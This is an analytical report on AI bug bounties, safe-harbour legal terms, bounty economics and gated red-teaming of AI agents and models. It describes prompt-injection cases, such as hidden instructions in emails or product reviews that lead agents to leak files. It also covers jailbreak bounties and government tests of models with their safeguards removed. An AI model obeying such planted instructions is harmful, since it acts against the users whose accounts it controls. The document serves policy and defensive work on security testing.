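Anthropic promises in its bounty policy not to take legal action over research "if you, in our sole determination, make a good-faith effort" to follow its rules. It says it will generally presume good faith in researchers who comply, but it reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide who is acting in good faith.

Anthropic does not explain in the policy why it keeps this discretion. It probably does so because no list of rules can cover every kind of abuse. Someone might test only their own accounts, write a proper report and still be gathering information for a criminal group. If the promise were unconditional, Anthropic might have to honour it even after learning this. Setting up a neutral judge of good faith would also take time and money.

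Researchers object that the protection is weakest when they most need it. A company has little reason to sue over a welcome report, but might judge a researcher's motives less generously after an embarrassing one. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition of a legal safe harbour was that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. In 2024 they criticised Meta and Anthropic for wording that left this judgement to the company, and Anthropic has kept its wording. HackerOne sides with the researchers and advises the two parties to try to agree, and to refer to common practice in security research if they cannot.

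The researchers have the better argument. Anthropic separately excludes extortion, data theft, disruption and attacks on other people's accounts, so it could sue over any of these without the "sole determination" clause. The clause also lets Anthropic withdraw protection from someone who has broken none of those rules. Anthropic could keep most of its protection against unforeseen abuse by promising not to sue unless it had reasonable grounds to believe that a researcher acted in bad faith, and a court could then review its decision.

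The 2024 proposal recommended a statement that the company regards the research as authorised under the CFAA. Anthropic does not make that statement, and it requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws. A promise not to sue is valuable, but a statement of authorisation would also help a researcher defend against a prosecution. If Anthropic changes its policy after a researcher discloses a flaw, the policy in force at the time of disclosure still applies to that flaw, but a researcher who is still investigating when the policy changes has no such assurance.

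The policy contains no promise about account suspension, although Anthropic can already recognise testers, who must register with a HackerOne email address and add their HackerOne name to the requests they send. Staff could check for these markers before closing an account. A criminal could join HackerOne too, so the markers should not give anyone immunity, but they would be a good reason to contact the account holder first.

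GitHub, the code-hosting company, is more generous and promises not to sue or notify the police over "accidental or good faith violations" of its bounty policy. A tester who misreads a rule therefore has some protection at GitHub, but could lose the presumption of good faith at Anthropic for the same mistake.

### The law as it stands

A company's promise cannot bind a prosecutor. In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The research must be solely for testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, and it must be designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public. The policy does not prevent private lawsuits, and the department can change it because it is not a statute.

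In comments to the US government, HackerOne (2025) complained that the policy does not explicitly cover AI testing for toxic content and other harms unrelated to security. Someone who shows that a hidden instruction can make an assistant leak a salary file is investigating a fairly ordinary security flaw, and the policy would probably cover them if the file and accounts were their own. Someone who tries to make a model write hate speech has a weaker claim to be covered. If a vendor calls injection a "safety" problem, a tester's legal position could therefore look worse than it is, although a prosecutor need not adopt the vendor's categories.

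US copyright law has a temporary exemption for good-faith security research. In 2024 campaigners asked for another, to cover research into bias and other harmful outputs of AI systems. They argued that account requirements, rate limits and models' safeguards were technical locks that researchers had to get around. The US Copyright Office refused the exemption that October, on the recommendation of its head, the Register of Copyrights.

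The Register did not dispute the value of the research. She concluded that section 1201 was not the obstacle, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), because the companies ran these systems on their own servers and could close accounts under their terms of service whatever copyright law allowed. She quoted Longpre and colleagues' observation that legal safe harbours do not prevent suspensions. She also found, on the evidence before her, that the researchers did not appear to be circumventing the kind of locks that section 1201 protects. The office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said the refusal was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

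Some researchers took the refusal as good news. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bounty company Bugcrowd, told Security Magazine that good-faith researchers could now use the techniques the Register had discussed without fear of reprisal under the DMCA. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy cautioned that a favourable explanation is not an exemption, and that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal. The cautious reading is safer, because the Register limited her analysis to AI systems that companies host online. The existing security exemption is more relevant to agent software that runs on the user's own computer, where a tester may be able to inspect and alter it.

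That exemption, listed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, will probably be renewed until October 2030. On 28 October 2026 the office announced that the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which needs a fuller review. The office has also grouped the proposals for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* gives supporters until 7 December 2026 to submit their evidence and opponents until 22 February 2027, with replies due on 22 March. Anyone who wants an exemption for AI research would need better evidence than in 2024 that copyright law itself prevents the work.

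The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Developers that sign this chapter agree to give qualified independent evaluators free access to those models, with some exceptions. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing or publishing within stated limits. These commitments offer both legal and technical safe harbour, but developers select the evaluators by criteria that they publish themselves, so an outsider who finds a flaw in an agent benefits much less.

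### Text planted on another company's website

These promises are easiest to apply when the tester and the vendor are the only parties, but tests of agents often involve others. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a shopping agent will obey an instruction hidden in a product review, and the agent's vendor runs a bounty with a generous safe harbour. The tester posts the review on a large retailer's public site, and over the next day forty shoppers' agents read it, including some made by other vendors.

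| Party | How the test affects it | Protection from the vendor's safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's vendor | Its product may obey the hidden text | The vendor will not sue if the tester followed its rules |
| The retailer | Its site carries a deceptive review | None; the retailer's terms apply |
| The shoppers | Their agents may act against their wishes | None against claims by shoppers |
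| Other agent vendors | Their products read the same text | None, unless they make their own promises |

The tester needed permission from the vendor to attack the agent, from the retailer to post the review, and from each shopper to send instructions through their account. The vendor could give only the first. HackerOne's AI safe harbour likewise covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. Anthropic's rules go further and forbid attacks that would compromise anyone else's account, so a tester who ran this test on Claude might lose Anthropic's protection as well.

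It is less clear whether planting the text would count as hacking. The tester never logs in to a shopper's computer, and each agent fetches the review by itself. But the tester intends the text to control software that can use the shopper's account, which looks a lot like indirect unauthorised access. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that applying the CFAA to attacks on AI models is legally complicated. The tester would also struggle to rely on the Justice Department's policy, because a test on forty unsuspecting shoppers is hard to describe as designed to avoid harm.

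A harmless instruction would reduce the danger. In the review, the tester could tell the agent only to open a particular page on the tester's server, which would record a visit if the attack worked. But the shoppers still would not have agreed to take part, and the server would log requests made on their behalf. The tester also could not predict how another vendor's agent would respond to the same instruction.

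Companies can support a researcher in a dispute with a third party, but that support is not permission to test. Companies that adopt HackerOne's AI safe harbour promise support if a third party brings a claim over authorised research. GitHub says it will pass a report's non-identifying details to an affected third party only after telling the researcher and getting that party's commitment not to sue. It will share the researcher's name only with their written consent. These limits protect someone who discovers by accident that a flaw affects another company, but they offer less protection to a tester who deliberately posted a deceptive review on that company's site, because the company may already know which account posted it.

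The problem can also arise when a model's developer welcomes testing but the business that runs the model does not. HackerOne noted in the 2024 copyright proceeding that a developer might join a bounty for biased outputs while companies that host its model on their own platforms do not. With agents, a researcher who has permission to test a model could easily face this problem when the model runs inside another firm's customer-service assistant.

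Testers are safest when they control everything except the vendor's product. They can put the review containing hidden text on their own website, keep the page away from search engines and other visitors, and send their own agent to read it from a test account with invented payment details. They then need little permission beyond the vendor's, as long as the web host's terms allow the page. This works about as well as a public test for most questions about whether the agent obeys hidden text.

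It will not reveal whether the retailer's site removes hidden text before an agent sees it. To check that, the tester also needs the agreement of the retailer, which could provide a test listing that only approved accounts can open. Similarly, with the vendor's consent, an employer could let a tester examine an agent connected to copies of the employer's real mailboxes and permission settings. This would expose mistakes in the employer's set-up, but the employer would have to choose whom to let in.

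## Public bug bounties: incentives, payments and the flood of AI-written reports

The case for opening an agent platform's bug bounty to everyone depends on four claims: outsiders find flaws that staff miss, a varied crowd finds more than a few similar experts do, payment brings in reports that would not otherwise arrive, and the vendor can handle the reports it receives. AI tools have cast the most doubt on the last claim, because anyone can now produce a convincing report of a non-existent flaw with almost no effort.

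### Who may join and what the vendors pay

OpenAI has two public programmes, both hosted by Bugcrowd. The older one covers ordinary security vulnerabilities. In 2024, OpenAI listed rewards of $200 to $6,500, with a maximum of $20,000. In March 2025, it raised the maximum to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings. It raised rewards again in November 2026. According to Pogorelec, the midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex or the API can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000.

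The base maximum for exceptional findings is still $100,000. Researchers can reach the advertised $172,000 only with bonuses, which depend partly on report quality and on their place in a five-tier loyalty scheme. OpenAI also plans short campaigns with separate bonuses for newly launched features. It promised to pay the difference on bounties awarded in the 30 days before the announcement.

The Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts prompt injections against agents, pays much less than the security programme, whose maximum is $100,000 (Quinn, *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*). The maximum under the safety programme's rules is $7,500, for a consistently reproducible, high-severity issue with clear steps for fixing it (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*). Researchers may attack only their own test accounts, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking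 down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*.

Suppose two people find different ways to steal the salary spreadsheet from the earlier example. The one who exploits a critical coding error in ChatGPT can earn $30,000, while the one who hides an instruction in an email can earn $7,500, even though the victim loses the same file. OpenAI can move reports between the programmes, so the difference may be smaller in practice, but researchers who rely on the published rewards will mostly look for coding errors.

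Anthropic made its private bug bounty public on 7 May 2026. Anyone with a HackerOne account can take part, except people on sanctions lists or living in countries under US sanctions. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw, and only once for flaws with the same underlying cause. Its policy has no scale of rewards, but includes a discretionary $100 for reports that lead Anthropic to describe a risk in its documentation. Anthropic treats products in research preview or beta as "non-core" for their first month, which presumably means smaller rewards. OpenAI's bonuses for new features seem more sensible, since outsiders are most likely to find flaws there.

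Google's AI programme is also public, and Google advertised rewards of up to $20,000 when it opened in October 2025. The programme had paid $390,000 by the end of that year, according to heise. Google paid $890,000 for AI vulnerabilities in all of 2025, about 5% of the $17.1 million it spent on bounties. Its Chrome bounty now has reward categories for the browser's AI features, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Microsoft also takes reports on consumer Copilot from the public.

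### What outsiders add

OpenAI's security programme rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, or roughly a dozen a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The total covers all of OpenAI's products, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. The restructuring email that hijacked OpenAI's assistant is more direct evidence, because it came from outside researchers. At a Google event in Tokyo in 2025, researchers submitted 70 valid reports about AI products and earned $400,000, heise reported.

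Outsiders found real flaws in these cases, but we don't know how soon the vendors' own staff would have found them. Vendors are also getting better at finding flaws themselves. At OpenAI, engineers on the Defense Factory project use the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes, and the company is planning a security sprint with an outside firm. As this work improves, more outside reports will probably describe flaws the vendor already knows about.

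Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, argues that a crowd of researchers is still valuable because people have different skills and ideas about how to attack a system. Sprague says that adding more AI models may not bring the same variety, especially when they have similar training data and examine the same targets (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*). HackerOne makes its money from crowds of researchers, so Sprague has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound.

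An invented example shows how much variety among testers matters. Suppose each tester, searching independently, has a 1 in 200 chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one of them finds it is about 10% with 20 testers and about 92% with 500. But if all 500 give the same model similar instructions, their searches are no longer independent, and together they may find little more than one of them would alone.

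The same arithmetic can support a gated programme. If a vendor picks 20 testers who each have a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the group has an 88% chance, nearly as good as the crowd of 500. The case for gating therefore depends on whether the vendor can tell in advance who is likely to succeed. A researcher's record is probably a decent guide for familiar coding errors, but it seems a worse one for prompt injection, where success may depend on knowing how a payroll department writes its emails or speaking a language the model handles badly.

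Researchers' own accounts suggest they are moving towards problems of this kind. In a HackerOne survey that Sprague cites, 72% of respondents named flaws in business logic as their fastest-growing category. One such flaw is a refund process that works as designed but is open to abuse. Agent hijacks often look similar, since the mail connector and the file search both do what their developers intended.

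### What money attracts

A researcher who works for money will take part if

*p × R > c*

where *p* is the chance of sending a valid report before anyone else does, *R* is the reward and *c* is the cost of the work. The numbers that follow are illustrative unless a source is named. If finding and documenting a flaw takes 40 hours and the researcher values an hour at $50, the cost is $2,000. A $7,500 reward then justifies the work only if the chance of success is above 27%. With a reward of $30,000, a 7% chance is enough.

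Maximum rewards are a poor guide to what researchers usually earn. A few days after the Safety Bug Bounty opened, Quinn found that it had rewarded two reports, with an average payment of $500. OpenAI's security programme had paid an average of $590.95 over the previous three months, when its maximum was already $100,000. Neither average would pay for 40 hours of work, even if success were certain. Rewards of that size might suit someone who works very quickly, finds a flaw by accident or enjoys the search. Two payments are too few to judge the safety programme by, and the November rise should have increased the security programme's average.

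Open entry also lowers each researcher's chance of being first. If five people find the same flaw and are equally likely to report it first, a $7,500 reward is worth $1,500 on average to each of them. This encourages them to report quickly rather than spend another day measuring how often an injection works. Anthropic reduces this problem somewhat by requiring that the first report be fully reproducible. But it also warns that reports about Claude Code's permission prompt will probably be duplicates, which puts the chance of being first close to zero for that whole group of flaws, whatever the reward.

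AI tools can cut *c* almost to nothing. Suppose someone spends $1 asking a model to look for a flaw and submits the result without checking it. If the report has a 1% chance of earning $500, it earns $5 on average, for a profit of $4, so the sender has an incentive to submit hundreds. A higher reward brings in more careful work, but it also makes this kind of guessing more profitable. OpenAI's bonus for high-quality reports rewards careful work without encouraging guessing as much, because unchecked reports are unlikely to earn it.

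The platforms' figures suggest that good reports have increased too. HackerOne's payments to researchers rose 26% year over year in the first half of 2026, Sprague told Zorz. The number of its programmes covering AI products doubled in two years, while valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose 222%. If both figures refer to the same period, valid reports per programme rose by about 60%. This is decent evidence that paid testers are finding more flaws in AI products, but the figures don't include how many invalid reports vendors had to read to find the valid ones. Vendors need that number most when deciding whether to run a public bounty.

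### The cost of checking

If a share *v* of reports is valid, a vendor has to check an average of 1/*v* reports to find one good one. With a checking cost of *t* per report, the vendor's cost for each valid report is

*t / v + R*

Suppose a vendor spends $100 checking each report. If 20% of reports are valid, it checks five for each valid one, which costs $500. If 5% are valid, it checks twenty, which costs $2,000.

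| Reward for a valid report | Total cost when 20% are valid | Total cost when 5% are valid | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $750 | $2,250 | 200% |
| $2,000 | $2,500 | $4,000 | 60% |
| $30,000 | $30,500 | $32,000 | 5% |

A flood of bad reports weakens the case for paying for minor flaws more than the case for paying for critical ones. For a vendor willing to pay $30,000 for a critical flaw, the extra triage cost would be small by comparison.

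According to heise, Google's open-source bounty received 192 reports in 2025 and rewarded 62 of them, a fairly healthy 32%. It paid just under $330,000 in total, an average of about $5,300 each. If checking each report had cost $100, triage would have added about $310 per rewarded report. If only 5% of reports had earned rewards, that figure would have risen to $2,000, which Google could still easily have afforded.

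A shortage of reviewers is harder to fix than a shortage of money, because hiring takes time and the people who can tell a subtle flaw from a convincing false report are often the ones who should be fixing flaws. A team that can check 100 reports a week will confirm 20 real flaws if 20% of its reports are valid, but only five if 5% are. If more than 100 reports arrive each week, the queue keeps growing, and reports of serious flaws wait behind false ones.

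The formula also leaves out the work of fixing bugs. A vendor that receives 50 valid reports a week and can fix only 10 will fall further behind each week, even if it never receives an invalid one. Volunteer projects are especially likely to have this problem.

### How programmes responded in 2026

In January, curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, became the first well-known project that year to stop paying bounties. In March, Google tightened the rules of its open-source bounty. According to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), Google was worried about reports with hallucinated explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw, and reports of bugs with little effect on security. The article describes the change as a refusal of AI-generated submissions, but it quotes Google only as requiring "higher-quality proof", such as a reproduction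 in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source code.

The following month the Internet Bug Bounty, which used pooled donations to reward people for finding flaws in open-source software, paused its payments. HackerOne, which runs it, gave a different reason. It said AI-assisted research was speeding up the discovery of flaws and the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted", according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Many of those findings were presumably real, so requiring stricter proof would not have helped much.

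Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, had relied on the fund since 2016 and had no budget of its own for rewards. The project still accepts and triages reports through HackerOne, so its bounty has in effect become a vulnerability disclosure programme. Without rewards, people who submit guesses for money will go elsewhere, as will professionals who need to be paid for 40 hours of work. The remaining reports will come mainly from users who stumble on a problem, employees of companies that depend on the software, and researchers who want public credit.

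GitHub kept paying for reports but split its programme. In a May post, it complained of a sharp increase in reports that lacked a proof of concept or described attack scenarios that failed under scrutiny. It began giving branded merchandise instead of money for minor findings that led to a fix. In July, GitHub (2026) announced a permanent invitation-only tier alongside the public one, with new rates from 27 July.

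| Severity | Public reward | Invited researcher's reward | Findings needed to qualify for an invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | Seven |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | Four |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | Two |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | One |

The public rates were at least 50% lower than the old ones at every level. Critical findings previously earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Invited researchers also get faster responses and closer contact with GitHub's engineers.

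GitHub's programme is therefore open to newcomers but reserves the best terms for people who have proved themselves. This is a reasonable way to shorten the queue, and basing entry on results is fairer than basing it on personal connections. But a stranger who finds a critical flaw gets at most a third of what an invited researcher would get for it. GitHub could remove much of this unfairness by paying the higher rate for the report that earns the invitation. Its rules already allow this, because it can award discretionary bonuses.

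In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributes the freeze to a surge of invalid AI-generated reports that overwhelmed reviewers. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, says that Google warned in March of a massive increase. Google also demanded stronger proof that month, but this evidently did not solve the problem.

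Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reports that Google has suspended its open-source bounty, which had paid up to $31,337 for the most serious flaws. Google says the vast majority of automated submissions are invalid and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. Its other programmes remain open, so researchers can still report flaws in its AI products. Intel has also suspended its bounty, which had paid as much as $150,000.

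Most of these retreats concern open-source code, which anyone can download and feed to a model. An agent platform's servers and internal code are usually harder to inspect, so unchecked guesses about them may be less convincing. Anthropic opened its bounty to the public the same month GitHub complained about the volume of reports, and OpenAI raised its rewards a month after Google's freeze. Developers of leading models can also use those models to check reports, which may make them less worried about a backlog.

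Vendors also seem to be moving money away from flaws that automated tools can find. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million and lowered its Chrome payments in spring 2026. Sprague likewise expects routine findings to earn less as automated tools improve. These changes are consistent with the vendor's side of the model, because the reports that small rewards attract are no longer worth the work of triaging them.

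### Making bad reports cost something

Requiring a working proof of concept makes the sender do some of the checking. GitHub now treats a report as incomplete if it describes a possible attack without showing that it works. Anthropic requires researchers to validate every finding, and may close false reports from scanners or AI tools as "Not Applicable". Neither company forbids AI. GitHub says it accepts AI tools as long as a person has verified the result. This rule is better than a ban, which would be nearly impossible to enforce and would deprive honest researchers of a useful tool.

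A reported flaw is harder to verify in an agent than in ordinary code. If a report claims that a file crashes a program, a reviewer can check by opening the file. The proof of a prompt injection may be a paragraph of text and a transcript, and a model can invent the transcript as easily as the flaw. The reviewer therefore has to set up accounts and run the attack several times.

A vendor could automate much of the work of checking reports. It could offer researchers a test account that contains a fake salary file, let them submit a malicious email, run the agent on it 50 times and count how often the file leaves the account. A false claim would use some computing time but no reviewer's time, and an honest researcher would get a measured success rate. The method would miss attacks that need an unusual connector or setting, so people would still have to read those reports.

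Reputation limits more directly reduce the incentive to send speculative reports. The sender who spends $1 on a report with a 1% chance of earning $500 can expect an average profit of $4. If each rejected report also costs the sender $5 in lost future earnings, that profit becomes a loss of about $1. For a careful researcher whose reports are valid half the time, the same penalty would average only $2.50 per report. Even a small penalty can therefore discourage guessing without deterring much serious work.

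Newcomers have no reputation to lose, so GitHub limits how many reports they can submit. HackerOne's Signal score measures the quality of a researcher's past reports, and researchers below GitHub's Signal threshold get up to four initial submissions. That is probably enough for someone with a real finding, but it will stop a determined spammer only if opening another account is difficult.

These limits are risky for people who report injections that work only some of the time, because a reviewer may see the attack fail on every try and reject the report. At GitHub, a report closed as "Not Applicable" may lower the researcher's Signal score, and a newcomer could lose access after a few honest reports like that. Reviewers should at least distinguish reports they could not reproduce from reports they found to be false.

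AI can also help with triage. Suppose 5% of reports are valid, and a model screens out 90% of the invalid ones while wrongly rejecting 5% of the valid ones. Of 100 reports, about 14 reach a human reviewer, and almost five of these are valid. At $100 per human check, triage costs $300 per valid report instead of $2,000, excluding the cost of running the model.

The valid reports that a triage model rejects may not be typical, because the model might misclassify unusual reports as nonsense. Unusual ideas are the main thing a public bounty offers. A vendor can measure this problem by having people read a random sample of the rejected reports. Reports about agents also create a particular security risk, because a good report of a prompt injection includes the injection itself, and the triage model could follow it. The model should therefore have no access to other researchers' reports and no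 ability to send messages or approve payments.

### Outside firms and Anthropic's dashboard

Anthropic has tried another way to protect the people who receive reports. It uses Claude to search widely used open-source software for vulnerabilities and publishes the results on a dashboard, last updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). Claude first produces "candidates", which are distinct crashes or suspected flaws that nobody has checked. Outside security firms help triage the findings and notify the maintainers, who get time to issue a fix before the details become public. Anthropic also reports some findings directly to maintainers.

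Here the organisation that generates the reports also arranges for someone to check them. In a public bounty, the recipient is responsible for checking them, which is why submitting guesses can be profitable. Anthropic also considers severity and how many reports a project already has when deciding whom to contact. This helps with the shortage of repair capacity that the Internet Bug Bounty faced.

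Anthropic defines the dashboard's "true positive rate" as the share of firm-reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real, including duplicates and flaws that the maintainers will not fix. Suppose the firms review 100 findings and confirm 90, of which 30 are duplicates and another ten will never be fixed. The true positive rate is 90%, but maintainers have only 50 new flaws to repair. If Claude or Anthropic's staff discard the weakest candidates before the firms' review, the rate will also be higher than the share of all candidates that are real.

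Duplicate reports can waste a good deal of maintainers' effort even when the true positive rate is high, because a maintainer who receives the same flaw twice has to do some of the triage twice. In the November update, Anthropic lowered its totals for findings reported to maintainers and findings they had acknowledged, because many duplicated its other findings. It also stopped counting some that it had withdrawn.

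The dashboard's commitment hashes would be useful in ordinary bounties. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code that it computes from the full record. Nobody can work out the flaw from the code, but once Anthropic releases the record, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the record has not changed since Anthropic published the code.

Vendors could also publish a hash of their record of each flaw they find internally. At present, when a vendor closes a report as a duplicate of internal work, the researcher cannot check the claim. If the vendor had published the hash before the report arrived, it could release the record after the fix and show that it already knew about the flaw. Researchers would then have less reason to suspect that vendors call reports duplicates to avoid paying.

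A large AI developer can pay outside security firms to review thousands of findings, but an individual hoping for a $2,000 reward cannot. Requiring independent review of every report would therefore shut out many of the unknown researchers whom open bounties are meant to attract. Vendors could reasonably require such review from companies that submit machine-generated findings in bulk, and let individuals prove their claims on a test account instead.

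## Gated testing: invited researchers, contractors, government institutes and auditors

A stranger can show that an attack works by using a test account with a fake salary file, without seeing anything confidential. Other tests require an unreleased model, a copy with its safeguards switched off, or the vendor's own code and incident records. Vendors give these only to people they have some reason to trust, mostly through bounties that researchers apply to join, contracted red teams, government institutes and formal audits.

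| Gate | Who selects the tester | Who pays | What the tester can see | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application-only bounty | The vendor, from applications | The vendor, for successful attacks | A product or safeguard, sometimes before release | Mainly the vendor, if testers sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Contracted red team | The vendor | The vendor, for the work | Whichever versions the vendor provides | The vendor, and the contractor if the contract allows |
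| Government institute | The government hires the staff; the vendor agrees to give access | Taxpayers | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | The institute, within its agreement with the vendor |
| Formal audit | Usually the audited company | Usually the audited company | Systems, documents and staff, depending on the level of audit | The auditor reports to the company; the public may get a summary |

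Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI developers usually negotiate each assessment separately under a confidential contract, and that they can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

### Bounties that researchers apply to join

OpenAI leaves most jailbreaks out of its public safety bounty, but it runs private campaigns on particular harms. ITPro reported that past campaigns covered biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. In July 2026 OpenAI turned the latest of these campaigns into a permanent private programme (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must already have a ChatGPT account. Accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement.

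The target is a universal jailbreak that defeats a biosafety challenge OpenAI defined in advance. OpenAI raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and may pay smaller amounts for partial successes. It ended testing of GPT-5.5 on 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope, but it intends the programme to cover later models.

Anthropic (2025) ran a similar programme with HackerOne in spring 2025, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that consistently gets past a model's safety measures across many topics. Participants tested an unreleased version of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers from an earlier programme took part, and others could apply if they were experienced red teamers or had shown skill at finding jailbreaks. When the programme ended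 in May, Anthropic moved the participants to a new one that tested the classifiers on Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic said it limited participation because a smaller group would let it give timely feedback. It did not mention secrecy, although participants were testing something it had not released. It also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on social media and other public platforms, which is sensible because criminals can find them there too.

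A vendor learns little about the spreadsheet theft from these bounties, because the theft is not a jailbreak. The format could still work for agents. A vendor could invite researchers to attack a new connector before launch and pay them for any way they find to extract a private file.

### Red teams that the vendor hires

Contractors are paid for their work even if they find no flaws, while bounty hunters usually earn nothing unless they find one. Vendors can therefore ask contractors to do tasks that bounties reward poorly, such as trying an injection several hundred times or confirming that a fix works.

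*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI had organised this testing since 2022. Staff first decided which risks to examine and chose people with relevant knowledge, such as scientists, lawyers or specialists in a region's politics. They then chose which versions of the model to give the testers, and supplied an interface, instructions and usually a set format for recording results. A typical record contained the exact exchange with the model, the type of problem, and a risk rating with reasons.

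Afterwards, staff compared the findings with OpenAI's policies and turned some of them into automated tests. For example, testers of GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI used their data to build safeguards and an evaluation that detects when the model departs from its assigned voice. Turning findings into automated tests is probably the best feature of the method, because the company can repeat the tests on every later version with little effort.

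Testing a model without safeguards can reveal dangerous abilities early, but such a model is harder to use and does not behave like the finished product. Testing the released product covers its real tools, monitoring and enforcement, but by then customers are exposed to any flaw the testers find. For an agent, early testing of the model alone would miss a mistake in the approval step that engineers add later, so the vendor would need to test again once the mail connector, default permissions and harness were in place.

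Contractors sometimes publish under their own names. The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither solved any in the hardest group. The firm also thanked OpenAI for its commitment to testing and security. A firm that hopes to work with OpenAI again has less reason to publish criticism than an outsider does, though its results may still be accurate.

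Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that OpenAI is planning a security sprint, a short and concentrated search for flaws, that will use AI and involve outside researchers. Combining the two makes sense if models produce suspected flaws quickly and experienced people work out which ones are real. OpenAI would also need to keep engineers free to fix them.

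### Government testers and models without safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside a government department. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute studied more than 30 leading systems in its first two years. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic work with AISI voluntarily.

In November 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, with the safeguards against hacking switched off. The model had to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building and securing the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for models to find.

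Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of the test, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network, so a real company might be harder to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also says that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use.

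These tests measured how well the models could hack, not the security of ChatGPT, Codex or any other agent platform, because the model was the attacker and the simulated network was the target. They are relevant here because they required access that OpenAI could not reasonably have offered to the public, even with a safe harbour and reputation scores. Offering the same version to anyone who accepted published rules would have given strangers a tool that could break into a well-secured network for less than the price of a cheap phone.

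The same kind of access could help testers find flaws in agents. Suppose a filter blocks a malicious email before the assistant reads it. An outside tester learns that the filter caught this email, but not whether the later approval step would have stopped the attack. A tester who can turn off the filter can check the approval step separately, which matters because someone will eventually write an email that the filter misses.

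Some of AISI's other work is closer to platform security. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking monitors that leading AI companies use internally and that an ordinary bounty hunter would never see.

### Dangerous findings and restricted publication

Supporters of gating argue first that some findings are dangerous to spread. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak can help people misuse a model before the developer has a defence. This argument is strong when the findings concern biological weapons, because one success could be catastrophic and nobody can withdraw the information once it spreads. It is weaker for a coding error in a mail connector, which the developer can patch before anyone publishes. Prompt injection falls between the two because it often has no complete fix.

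Confidentiality has a drawback, because it also hides information that would not help attackers. If every tester has signed a non-disclosure agreement, customers cannot find out how many people tested the product, how long they had or whether the vendor fixed what they found. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing where participants from companies, government and universities all wanted more transparency. CSET also points out that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. Customers therefore learn almost nothing from a vendor's statement that "external experts tested the product" unless the vendor gives details.

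Vendors could withhold the working attack and publish most of the rest. For Zero Energy, AISI disclosed the number of runs, the costs and its own set-up error without releasing a model that could repeat the break-ins. An independent reviewer can also check what a company has removed. Brundage and colleagues report that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version of one company safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

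### Unreleased systems and dependence on the vendor

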